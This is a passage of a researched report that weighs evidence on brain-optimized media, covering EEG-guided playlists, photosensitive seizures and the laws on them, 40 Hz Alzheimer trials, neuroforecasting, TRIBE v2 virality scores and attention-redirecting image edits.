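| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49 |

The EEG-guided playlist for increasing pleasure scored significantly higher on pleasure than both playlists meant to reduce it, and caused significantly more chills than one of them. Comparing the two playlists meant to increase pleasure isolates the value of EEG, and they did not differ significantly in chills (p = 0.24) or pleasure (p = 0.44). The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from EEG, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in pleasure runs from about −4 to 22 points.

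Kondoh and colleagues report that pleasure decoded from EEG was higher during the EEG-guided playlist than during the version without EEG guidance. But they decoded it with the same model that had helped choose the songs, so the playlist could have raised the decoded value without making listeners enjoy the music more.

Keio University's press release *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026) overstates the study's evidence. It says the system outperformed methods based on acoustics alone, although the listeners' own reports showed no significant advantage. According to the paper's declaration of interests, all its authors work for VIE, which makes the earphones.

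Simply asking people what gives them chills seems to have worked better than any of the models. The three songs that people brought themselves produced an average of 20.7 chills, about twice as many as the six chosen songs in the best playlist.

After each playlist of about ten minutes, the researchers asked people whether they were in a comfortable state, which was the study's closest measure of mood. The average answer was 69 out of 100 after the EEG-guided playlist for increasing pleasure, 62 after the version without EEG, and 56 to 57 after the two playlists meant to reduce pleasure. Only the differences between the first playlist and the two pleasure-reducing ones were significant. The choice of music therefore probably affected how people felt immediately afterwards, but the researchers did not follow them long enough to show a lasting change in mood.

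A listener can be part of such a loop without knowing it. In another experiment that Sayal and colleagues review, people heard classical music while the strength of their alpha waves, a brain rhythm linked to relaxed wakefulness, controlled its volume. They knew only to listen with their eyes closed. They had to wear an electrode on the back of the head, but an EEG sensor built into earphones would be much easier to overlook.

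## Flashing light and photosensitive seizures

Flashing light can affect the brain regardless of what the viewer thinks of it, unlike music, whose effect depends on what the listener knows and likes. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, it can trigger a seizure, which makes it the clearest case of screen content forcing a brain into an abnormal state.

### From flicker to seizure

Each flash makes many neurons in the visual cortex respond at about the same moment. If the flashes come at regular intervals, so do the responses, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a rhythm that matches the flashing. Researchers call this entrainment. King's College London's *Can listening to certain sounds really treat Alzheimer's disease?* compares it to the way people start moving in time with music. The comparison may overstate the effect, since the brain can respond to every flash without changing any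 of the rhythms it produces by itself.

Marisol Soula, György Buzsáki and colleagues at New York University used a light flashing 40 times a second to measure how far the effect spreads in mice. Alzforum's *Does Flashing Light Really Lower Cortical Amyloid?* reports that more than a quarter of the neurons in the visual cortex fired in unison, but only 7 per cent of those in the hippocampus, a deeper area important for memory. In older recordings that Soula analysed, a much slower rhythm had recruited almost half of the visual neurons and up to a third of the hippocampal ones.

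In most people, brain activity follows the rhythm of the flashes and stops doing so when the flashes stop. In susceptible people, flashing can trigger an abnormal discharge, in which large groups of neurons fire together far more strongly than usual. Doctors call this a photoparoxysmal response when they see it on an EEG. It may cause no symptoms, or it may grow into a seizure, which can be anything from a brief lapse of awareness to a convulsion. According to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, careful doctors can evoke the response repeatedly in an awake patient without causing a convulsion. Susceptibility has a strong genetic component, but its exact mechanism is still unclear.

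About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to an estimate in *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*. The abnormal EEG response to flashing light is much more common, occurring in 8.9 per cent of normal children and 0.5 per cent of normal men, according to the same report. Even the rate in men is 20 times the prevalence of the epilepsy, so most people with the response presumably never develop the epilepsy. The response appears mainly between the ages of 5 and 20, and only about a quarter of patients lose their photosensitivity in their twenties and thirties. *Reflex Epilepsy* estimates that 2 to 10 per cent of people with epilepsy are photosensitive, and that the condition is twice as likely in females.

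These are small proportions, but television audiences are large. If 10 million people watch a programme and they are typical of the population, about 2,500 of them have photosensitive epilepsy. A children's programme with the same size audience probably reaches more people with the condition.

### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, TV Tokyo showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that included roughly five seconds of flashing light. About 12,000 people, most of them children, reported symptoms ranging from nausea to seizures, and nearly 700 went to hospital, according to Time. TV Tokyo apologised the next day and suspended the programme.

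The number of these children who had seizures is sometimes overstated. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, report that 685 children sought medical attention. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* describes the same 685 as having had seizures. Seeking medical attention does not show that a child had a seizure, and even if all 685 did, they would be only about 6 per cent of those who reported symptoms.

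In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew put the share with photosensitive epilepsy far lower, at a "minuscule fraction". They attribute most of the outbreak to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety spreads through a group and causes real symptoms. They say a fairly small number of children had genuine seizures, and dramatic news reports about them then made many others feel ill.

This explanation fits the scale of the outbreak, though Radford and Bartholomew inferred it afterwards from the pattern of events. Flashing light can also cause visual disturbances and migraines, so some of the children without epilepsy may have been reacting to the cartoon itself. If Radford and Bartholomew are broadly right, the flashing directly affected a susceptible few, and the news coverage affected many more children through what families believed had happened.

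Nobody involved in the episode had optimized anything to produce a particular brain response or meant any harm. A similar accident had already happened in 1993, when a British television commercial set off seizures in three viewers.

### Deliberate attacks

Others have since used flashing images to cause seizures on purpose. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes an attack that took place while Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society, a British charity. Trolls flooded the charity's online profile with images and GIFs meant to induce seizures. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after engaging with the fundraiser.

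The attackers knew only where people with epilepsy were likely to be. They had no encoding model and no recordings of anyone's brain. About 1 person in 4,000 in the general population is at risk, compared with between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 people with epilepsy, a rate 80 to 400 times as high. This kind of targeting therefore relies on knowing that someone belongs to a vulnerable group, which an attacker can learn from a charity's followers or a patient forum without any measurement.

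### Limits on flashing

After the accidents of the 1990s, Britain and Japan drew up limits for broadcasters. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes an international version as Recommendation BT.1702. The current edition is ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023).

The guideline defines a flash as a pair of opposite changes in brightness, such as a rise followed by a fall, above a minimum size. It also covers changes to or from a saturated red. Up to three isolated flashes are acceptable. A longer sequence breaks the guideline if the flashes cover more than a quarter of the screen and more than three occur within any one second. Photographers' flashes in one corner of a news picture would therefore pass, and so would a full-screen effect that flashes twice a second.

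Regular patterns can also trigger seizures. Some authorities treat a picture with more than five pairs of clear light and dark stripes as potentially harmful if the stripes fill more than 40 per cent of the screen, or more than 25 per cent if they flash or change direction.

ITU warns that flashing lasting more than five seconds might be risky even within these limits. Television pictures also flicker slightly as the screen refreshes, so broadcasters can't remove the risk for the most susceptible viewers. Limits strict enough to protect those viewers would spoil the picture for everyone else, so ITU suggests that manufacturers could build optional filters into television sets.

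The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set a similar rule for websites. They allow no more than three flashes in any second unless the flashes are small or faint enough to fall below set thresholds. A stricter version of the rule removes that exception. Jordan and Vanderheiden compare these guidelines with four other sets.

All these limits concern brightness, colour, area and timing, which software can measure in the video file without any information about the viewers. ITU recommends such software as an aid to production staff. Venera Technologies, which sells testing software, reports in *Automated File QC System Update For Photosensitive Epilepsy (PSE)* (2019) that the United Kingdom has required automatic testing of all television programmes since 1 January 2019, after a complaint to the regulator Ofcom exposed inconsistent readings of the rules. A similar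 test for images that drive chosen neurons would be much harder to write, because very different pictures can excite the same neurons.

Broadcast limits do not cover flashing light from other sources. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had prolonged absence seizures triggered by a popular toy pen. Medication and avoiding triggers controlled the seizures in both girls. Gasparini and colleagues argue that current rules do not adequately cover products with LED lights.

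The limits also don't stop someone from posting a file directly to a charity's page to cause a seizure. Section 183 of the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, nicknamed "Zach's law", makes this a criminal offence. It came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024, and The Next Web (2024) called it a world first.

It is an offence to send flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, intending that a person with epilepsy will be harmed by viewing them. The sender must also believe that a particular person they know or suspect to have epilepsy might see the images, or it must be reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers. The second condition covers attacks on a public page, where the sender may not know any of the victims. Anyone who shows the images to someone on a device also commits an offence if they know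 or suspect that the viewer has epilepsy and intend harm. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

"Harm" includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone had a seizure. They must prove intent, so an accident like the 1997 broadcast would not be a crime under this section. The company that runs the website doesn't count as the sender.

### Light and sound at 40 hertz

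Attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease with flickering light test whether entrainment can have lasting effects. In 2016, Li-Huei Tsai's laboratory at MIT reported results from mice bred to develop amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. An hour of light flashing at 40 hertz halved the soluble amyloid in the mice's visual cortex, and a week of daily sessions cleared two thirds of the amyloid plaques there. The laboratory later added sound and reported that the effects reached more of the brain and that memory improved.

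Soula and colleagues could not reproduce the main result. After a week of daily light, amyloid and plaques in their mice fell only slightly, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Buzsáki also pointed out that putting a mouse in a new environment makes many more hippocampal neurons fire in rhythm than the light does. The two studies differed in ways that might matter. Soula's team used more mice but measured amyloid in preserved tissue, a method that may be less sensitive. Its mice also avoided the light, whereas Tsai said that hers had shown no signs of stress. Tsai agreed that the rhythm evoked by flashing is probably different from the brain's own rhythm at that frequency. The Transmitter's *Putting a bright idea to the test* reported that, nearly eight years after the first result, nobody could explain how the stimulation might reduce amyloid.

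Early results in people looked impressive. *Gamma sensory stimulation in mild Alzheimer's dementia* reported on five patients. Three of them kept a strong EEG response to the stimulation and declined less than similar patients in other studies, although a result from three people without a randomized control group can't establish that a treatment works. Cognito Therapeutics, which Tsai co-founded, said that in its first trial the stimulation had reduced cognitive decline by 76 per cent and functional decline by 77 per cent.

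The company's much larger trial, HOPE, compared its light and sound goggles with a sham treatment for 12 months. Picower Institute's *Mild Alzheimer’s patients benefit from 40Hz sensory stimulation in national clinical trial* gives these results, announced on 16 November 2026:

| Group | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 663 | Missed the trial's primary endpoint |
| Moderate Alzheimer's | 268 | No clinical benefit |
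| Mild Alzheimer's | 395 | Decline 47–56% slower on three measures, no significant benefit on some others |
| Mild, used the device at least 70% of the intended time | 169 | Decline 64–82% slower on the same three measures |

The primary endpoint combined a measure of daily functioning with a test of mental ability. The institute, where Tsai works, put the mild group's gains in its headline. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Kombinierte Licht- und Klangstimulation gegen Alzheimer verfehlt Studienziel* (2026), which reports 673 participants, led with the missed endpoint and noted that independent experts were cautious about the subgroup.

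The experts' caution seems right. The researchers had planned to analyse the mild group separately, which makes the finding more credible than one they searched for afterwards. But a subgroup can still do well by chance when a trial fails overall. Two of the three improved measures also overlap, because one uses a subset of the other's questions. The figures for the most diligent users are even weaker evidence, since people who keep up a routine for a year may be healthier or have more help at home. Cognito plans to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, but only another trial in people with mild disease could settle whether the benefit is real.

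A year of repeated entrainment has not clearly changed how patients function, even though they wanted it to work. If the benefit in patients with mild disease is confirmed, it is a general slowing of decline, measured at the end of a year of treatment, and it might fade once they stop using the goggles.

### Why a seizure is a poor model for steering thoughts

Flicker affects the brain strongly because it makes neurons do the same thing at once. Steering what someone thinks would presumably require a particular pattern instead, with some neurons becoming more active and others not. Gaziv and colleagues struggled to produce such patterns at ten sites in a monkey's brain. A seizure interrupts thinking but doesn't replace it with a chosen thought. The flashing can't carry a message, because it would have much the same effect in a cartoon as in an election broadcast.

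Harmful flashing is also hard to hide. ITU expects potentially harmful flashes and patterns to be "obviously discernible", whereas concern about optimized media is mainly over changes that viewers would miss. Most people can watch the same flashing without having a seizure.

The experiments on optimized images and music, however, were too small to reliably detect a severe reaction as rare as photosensitive epilepsy. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people, which is enough to estimate a typical person's response. But a random sample of that size would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone with a condition that affects 1 person in 4,000. Nobody has found a comparable group whose moods or beliefs are unusually easy to steer with images, but experiments with a few dozen volunteers could not rule one out.

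## Neuromarketing and predicting audiences from brain data

Advertisers usually care more about how millions of ordinary people will respond than about a few unusually sensitive viewers. Neuromarketing is market research that uses measurements of the brain or body. Its promoters may claim that brain responses predict what will sell, that they predict it better than asking people does, or that a company can use them to make content that sells more. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, brain responses could predict sales without helping a company increase them.

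### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

Neuroforecasting means predicting a large population's choices from the brain responses of a small group. Researchers typically average the group's response to each song, advertisement or article, then check whether the items with the strongest responses did best with the wider public.

Berns and Moore (2012), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, used brain scans of 27 teenagers listening to songs by little-known artists. They had collected the scans for a study of peer influence and only later compared them with sales. Songs that had produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in anticipating rewards, tended to sell better over the next three years. The relationship was weak, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in sales.

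In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012) scanned about 30 smokers as they watched three television campaigns for a quit-smoking hotline. They measured activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in judging value and thinking about oneself. The campaign that produced the most activity there also produced the largest rise in calls.

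In *A neural model of valuation and information virality*, Scholz, Baek and colleagues (2017) showed people 80 health articles from The New York Times. They found that activity in the ventral striatum (which includes the accumbens) and the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict how often readers had shared each article online.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned people's brains while they decided whether to give money to documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Weeks later, the researchers checked which films had reached their funding targets. In *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014) used EEG to measure how similar viewers' brain responses were, rather than how strong they were.

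| Study | People measured | Material | Forecast from brain data | Forecast from asking the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berns and Moore | 27 | Songs | About 10% of variation in sales | Not significant |
| Falk and colleagues | About 30 | 3 campaigns | Correct order | Wrong order |
| Dmochowski and colleagues | 12 | 20 Super Bowl advertisements | 66% of variation in public ratings | 59% |
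| Genevsky and colleagues (2017) | 30 | 36 crowdfunding appeals | 59.1% of outcomes correct | 52.9% |
| The same team's replication | 32 | 36 crowdfunding appeals | 61.1% of outcomes correct | 55.8% |
| Scholz and colleagues (2017) | 41 and 39 | 80 articles | Improved on forecasts from self-reports | Less accurate than with brain data added |

Doré, Scholz and colleagues (2020) extended these findings in *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity*. They found that a pattern of activity across the whole brain was associated with how widely people shared health articles, beyond what single regions and self-reports could explain. However, *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* describes neuroforecasting studies as still limited in number and scope. Overall, brain responses seem to carry some information about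 what will be popular.

### Is a scan better than a survey?

Several of the comparisons in the table are weaker than they appear, so it overstates how consistently brain data outperforms asking people. *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease*, a review, cites Falk's work as evidence that brain activity can predict a public health campaign's success better than self-reports. But that work compared only three campaigns, which can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would have matched the hotline calls one time in six.

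People's own ratings of the advertisements also correlated with the public's ratings almost as strongly as the EEG measure did (0.77 against 0.81). With only 20 advertisements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the EEG correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, so the difference is little reason to prefer an EEG to a questionnaire.

The crowdfunding results look less impressive when compared with simple forecasts. In the first study, 83 per cent of appeals illustrated with a face reached their target, compared with 50 per cent of those illustrated with text and 17 per cent of those showing a place. Predicting success for faces and failure for places would have given the correct result for 26 of the 36 projects, or 72 per cent, although this rule benefits from hindsight. In the replication, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would have been 61.1 per cent accurate,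 the same as the brain model.

Accumbens activity still predicted funding after the researchers controlled for the type of picture, so the signal may be real. But a film-maker could learn more by noticing which pictures succeed. Brain data are also a poor substitute for asking someone what they want. When the researchers tried to predict what each person in the scanner would choose, predictions from self-reports were right 86.4 per cent of the time, and those from activity in selected brain regions only 57.8 per cent.

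Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation of why brain data might nevertheless help to forecast a crowd. They divide the value that person $i$ places on option $o$ into a part that most people share and a personal part:

$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

The shared part, $V_{ao}$, might be an immediate emotional response, while the personal part, $V_{io}$, reflects someone's memories and circumstances. A choice depends on both. In a small group, the personal parts don't fully cancel out, so a measurement closer to the shared part could better forecast what the crowd will choose. This fits the finding that responses were more alike across people in the accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

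The researchers tested the idea by using laboratory data from two earlier experiments to forecast the choices of new internet samples. These are the shares of variation that the forecasts explained:

| New sample | Laboratory choices alone | Brain activity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, people most like the laboratory group | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Crowdfunding, people least like it | 8% | 23% | 27% |
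| Videos, people most like the laboratory group | Under 1% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, people least like it | 4% | 23% | 27% |

When the laboratory group resembled the target audience, people's answers predicted crowdfunding outcomes about as well as their brain scans did. Surveys are also usually much cheaper than scans, so a company could often do better by surveying a more representative group. The video results are more favourable to brain data, but only the internet samples were new, so any quirk in the original scans would affect both sets of forecasts.

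### When viewers' brains respond alike

The measure that Dmochowski's team used, inter-subject correlation, is based on the idea that a gripping scene makes people attend to the same thing at the same time. When a scene is dull, one viewer may think about dinner while another looks around the room, and their brain signals drift apart. In its simplest form, the measure is the average correlation across all pairs of viewers:

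$$\text{ISC} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of viewers and $x_i$ is viewer $i$'s brain signal over time. Twelve viewers make 66 pairs. Dmochowski's team first found the combinations of electrodes that made the viewers' signals most alike, then used the similarity in the strongest three combinations.

They also recorded the brain activity of 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. The similarity of their responses to each scene explained 16 per cent of the variation in how often the original audience had tweeted. Similarity over the previous three minutes explained 36 per cent of the minute-by-minute variation in audience size. These three-minute windows overlap, so the 86 minutes the researchers analysed are not 86 independent tests.

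A high inter-subject correlation doesn't show that viewers like what they see. Earlier studies found higher correlations during intense and unpleasant scenes, and people also tweet about things they hate. Dmochowski and colleagues accept that their measure may reflect interest more than preference.

Results since then have been mixed. *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* reports that people were more likely to share content that produced similar brain responses across viewers. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, the similarity of viewers' brain signals didn't significantly predict how much money entrepreneurs raised (a correlation of 0.13). A different EEG measure, which compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount raised.

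### Small samples and misread feelings

Such a high correlation deserves caution. Neuroforecasting studies often have too few songs or advertisements, which is a bigger problem than having few participants because each item provides only one outcome to predict. The reported p-values in the entrepreneur study imply that it had about 14 pitches, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Small studies can therefore produce significant results only when the effects they find are large, and some of those effects may be large by luck. Researchers can also choose from many brain regions, time windows and EEG measures, which gives them more chances to find one that fits the outcomes.

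Even a reliable forecast does not show what people felt. Psychologists call it reverse inference when someone reasons backwards from an active brain region to a feeling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 80 per cent of pleasant moments and 40 per cent of other moments, and that a fifth of all moments are pleasant. The chance that an active region signals pleasure is then

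$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In 2011 the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom argued in The New York Times that people love their iPhones. His evidence was that the sound and sight of a ringing phone activated the insula. More than 40 neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex is hard to interpret. More activity there went with more calls in Falk's study, but it didn't forecast crowdfunding success. Dmochowski's team found that the public tended to like the Super Bowl advertisements that produced the most similar EEG responses among viewers. When the team scanned a new group watching the same advertisements, the region was less active during those ones. A marketer who tried to maximize activity in this region could not be sure whether doing so would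 help or hurt sales.

### TRIBE v2

Scanning even 30 people is slow and expensive, so a model that predicts their responses would make neuroforecasting far cheaper. On 26 March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents the model as a tool for neuroscience and for research on neurological disorders.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. Three existing AI models turn the video frames, the soundtrack and the transcript into lists of numbers, twice for every second. Another network, a transformer, combines these lists over windows of 100 seconds and predicts brain activity once a second at 20,484 points on the cortex. The team shifted the scans by five seconds during training to allow for the slow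 response of blood flow. During training, they also randomly hid one or more of the inputs, so the model can handle a silent film or a podcast.

Meta trained its model for predicting brain responses on about 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on another 695 people, according to the paper's breakdown of the data. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* says that Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, but those figures describe the whole dataset.

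In the best test dataset, in which 176 people watched film clips, the model's predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation. That was twice the correlation for the typical individual in the group, because a single person's scan is noisy. The model also reproduced well-known findings, such as the face area's stronger response to faces. Its accuracy was still rising as the team added training data, but was two to three times lower in regions beneath the cortex.

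According to Meta's documentation, *TRIBE v2*, the released model predicts activity for an "average" person and covers only the surface of the cortex. It therefore leaves out the accumbens, although the paper also describes predictions for deeper regions that include it. Fernandez's *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* is an add-on that predicts activity in some deep regions, such as the amygdala, so this gap may not last.

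*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) used TRIBE v2 to try to reproduce an earlier fMRI study of charts and diagrams. The model's predictions agreed best with the real scans in visual areas. It has no natural way to account for a viewer's task, which is a serious limitation for marketing because someone comparing prices may respond to an advertisement differently from someone waiting for it to end. The paper recommends comparing the model's output with real scans only qualitatively.

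### Virality scores

Meta released TRIBE v2 under a licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) that forbids commercial use, but marketing tools based on it appeared almost immediately. Four days after the release, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO* (Yesilyurt, 2026) described a tool for search-engine marketing that converts text to speech and predicts the brain's response to it. Another tool, *TRIBE2*, is offered as a way to predict where a video loses its viewers.

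The developer prakhar-bhartiya, in *TRIBE Virality*, explains how one of these scores works. The tool takes a video of up to 60 seconds, averages the predicted activity in various regions into five sub-scores, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100:

| Sub-score | Weight | Regions that stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 30% | Orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex |
| Emotion | 25% | Anterior insula, anterior cingulate |
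| Attention | 20% | Visual and auditory cortex, intraparietal sulcus |
| Social relevance | 15% | Medial prefrontal cortex, temporoparietal junction, precuneus |
| Novelty | 10% | Parahippocampal and posterior cingulate cortex |

This formula relies on reverse inference. Its reward score omits the accumbens, which has the best record in neuroforecasting, and uses prefrontal areas with a more mixed record. Its emotion score is also flawed because strong emotion doesn't always help. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* reports that anti-smoking banners got fewer clicks when they produced brain responses typical of negative emotion. The developer calls the score a heuristic based on intuitions about what does well online, and warns that it doesn't guarantee reach.

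According to its description, the tool is for social media and advertising content. A company that used it to improve paid advertisements would probably breach Meta's licence, but the software would not prevent this. The researchers who studied charts found that running the model took only about a gigabyte of graphics memory, so a company would not need much computing power.

### Testing predictions on YouTube

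The most direct public test of whether TRIBE's predictions track what audiences do is by Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. They ran the model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, science and talks. YouTube shows which parts of a video people replay most, and the researchers compared this with the overall strength of the predicted brain response at each second:

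$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}P_{t,v}^2}$$

Here $P_{t,v}$ is the predicted activity at point $v$ on the cortex at time $t$, and $V$ is the number of points. Because the values are squared, a large fall in activity counts as much as a large rise.

A simple correlation could be misleading, because people often replay openings and the predicted response also tends to change over a clip. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed a smooth trend from both curves before comparing them. The average correlation was then 0.058 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). The correlation for soundtrack loudness was 0.040, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.74).

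Analyzing particular parts of the cortex, including the medial prefrontal area, didn't help predict replays. Sahu and Pandey also built models of four individual people to predict how alike their brain responses would be. This predicted similarity did not correlate with replays either, but the models were only modestly accurate. The results make a correlation larger than about 0.14 unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

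The researchers trained another program to predict replays from the predicted brain activity, but it did no better than guessing the average replay curve of the other videos. On videos the program had not seen, both methods' predictions correlated with the real replays at 0.47. With a stricter correction for position, the trained program's predictions matched a video's own replays (0.14) no better than those of unrelated videos (0.15). Without these checks, a vendor could easily report the 0.47 in good faith as a strong effect.

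Sahu and Pandey are unclear about which version of TRIBE they tested. They describe the model as the winner of a 2025 competition and cite the paper on the first version, but they give the released file's name as "facebook/tribev2" and analyse predictions at 20,484 points. The first version had only about 1,000 outputs, so they must have used TRIBE v2.

The test has several limits. YouTube shows replay data only for popular videos, and those in the test had between 80,000 and 9 billion views. The predicted responses didn't help rank the videos by views or likes, but a sample that included unpopular videos would be a fairer test. The released model leaves out the nucleus accumbens. People may also replay a moment because they missed a word rather than because they enjoyed it. Sahu and Pandey suggest testing a model that includes deep brain regions against better data on when viewers stop watching.

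### Do predicted brain responses add anything?

Even if TRIBE's output had predicted replays, the brain part of the model might not have been the reason. TRIBE calculates its output entirely from a clip's video, sound and text, so the output can't contain information about the clip that those inputs lack. At most, it could arrange that information in a more useful way. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare how well the predicted brain response and the ordinary features that went into it each predict replays.

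Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, made this comparison for memorability, meaning how likely people are to recognize a short clip later. He used the same simple regression to predict memorability from TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses and from the visual features that the model calculates before its brain-prediction stage. These are the correlations between predicted and actual rankings:

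| Trained on | Tested on | Predicted brain response | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Other clips from Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | Other clips from VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Before scoring the features, Rodrigues predicted that the brain responses would score at least 0.02 higher on Memento10k, but they scored 0.05 lower. On VideoMem they scored higher by a similar amount, and further checks suggest that this reversal is not due to chance. It is unclear why the two collections differ, though VideoMem's clips are longer.

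The brain predictions therefore captured something useful on one dataset, but a company could not know in advance whether they would help with its own videos. If Rodrigues had tested only the transfer from Memento10k to VideoMem, he could have concluded that brain-based features work better on new material, but the reverse transfer contradicts that. He also notes that recent systems for predicting memorability, which use ordinary image and language features, reach correlations of 0.67 to 0.74.

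Sahu and Pandey made a similar comparison on YouTube. They found weak evidence that the visual features contained information about which moments people replayed, and no evidence that the predicted brain response retained it. They suggest that a model trained to predict a typical response loses what makes a particular moment unusual. This explanation is tentative because the evidence for the visual signal is borderline.

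### Making content that sells more

The idea of increasing sales by acting on the brain without people noticing is much older than these models. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to notice, and that popcorn sales rose by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent. The story caused public alarm, but Vicary never produced evidence for it. In 1962 he admitted to Advertising Age that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and researchers now generally regard the result as a fabrication.

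Later studies found little sign of such power. *A meta-analysis of consumer choice and subliminal advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and people's choices.

Hidden messages can affect people's choices under narrow conditions. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, repeatedly flashed the name of the soft drink Lipton Ice while people did an unrelated task on a computer. Only thirsty people were then more likely to choose that drink. In *The workings and limits of subliminal advertising* (2011), Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues found that the method worked only for brands people did not already drink regularly. In these experiments, people made their choice almost immediately, and the message was chosen for its meaning, not for any brain response. The results suggest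 that a hidden prompt can sometimes influence how people satisfy an existing want, which is a much weaker effect than creating the want.

Neuroforecasting research has come closest to designing more persuasive content in an experiment reported in *Invoking self-related and social thoughts impacts online information sharing* (Scholz, Baek and Falk, 2023). Earlier scans had linked sharing to activity in brain regions involved in thinking about oneself and other people. The researchers therefore added short prompts to health articles, encouraging readers to think about how sharing might make them look good or bring them closer to others. The prompts affected sharing in a sample of 53 young adults. But a copywriter could have thought of the same appeals without seeing a brain scan. To show that the scans helped, the researchers would have had to compare their prompts with prompts written without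 brain data.

No published experiment appears to have shown that editing content with brain data increases sales more than ordinary editing does. The nearest comparison is Kondoh's experiment on choosing music, in which playlists that used listeners' EEG did not produce significantly more pleasure than playlists chosen from the sound of the songs alone.

A good forecast also may not lead to better editing. If an appeal produces accumbens activity and attracts donors because its subject is interesting, brightening the picture until the predicted activity rises would not attract more donors. An editor who repeatedly changes a video to raise a predicted response may also end up exploiting the model's mistakes, as happened with the images for monkeys.

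A fair test would give two groups of editors the same footage, budget and time, but give brain predictions to only one group. Researchers would then show the finished advertisements to randomly chosen audiences and count purchases. A third group of editors should be able to test drafts on real viewers, because companies can already do this online and a click is much closer to a sale than a predicted change in blood oxygen is.

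## Optimizing for attention and belief without brain data

A company that can count clicks, seconds watched or changes of opinion can improve its content without knowing anything about the brain. It tries several versions of a picture, a feed or an argument and keeps the ones people respond to.

### Edits that redirect the eyes

A saliency model is a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people will look in a picture. It can guide a search in the same way as an encoding model. If $s_p(x)$ is the share of looking that the model predicts for pixel $p$ of image $x$, a designer who wants people to look at region $R$ searches for

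$$x^*=\arg\max_x \sum_{p\in R} s_p(x)$$

among versions of the picture that still look realistic. To make people overlook the region, the designer minimizes the same sum.

*Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) uses a saliency model to hide distractions, such as clutter behind someone on a video call, by recolouring them, camouflaging them or painting them out. The researchers call these edits drastic but realistic, and eye tracking showed that they shifted people's gaze as intended. *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020) describes a system that edits a photograph to draw attention towards a chosen part, while trying to keep the image natural. The researchers collected approximate gaze data from about 50 people per image and asked about 25 others how heavily edited each picture looked. The system moved attention more than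 one earlier method, less than another and about as much as a third.

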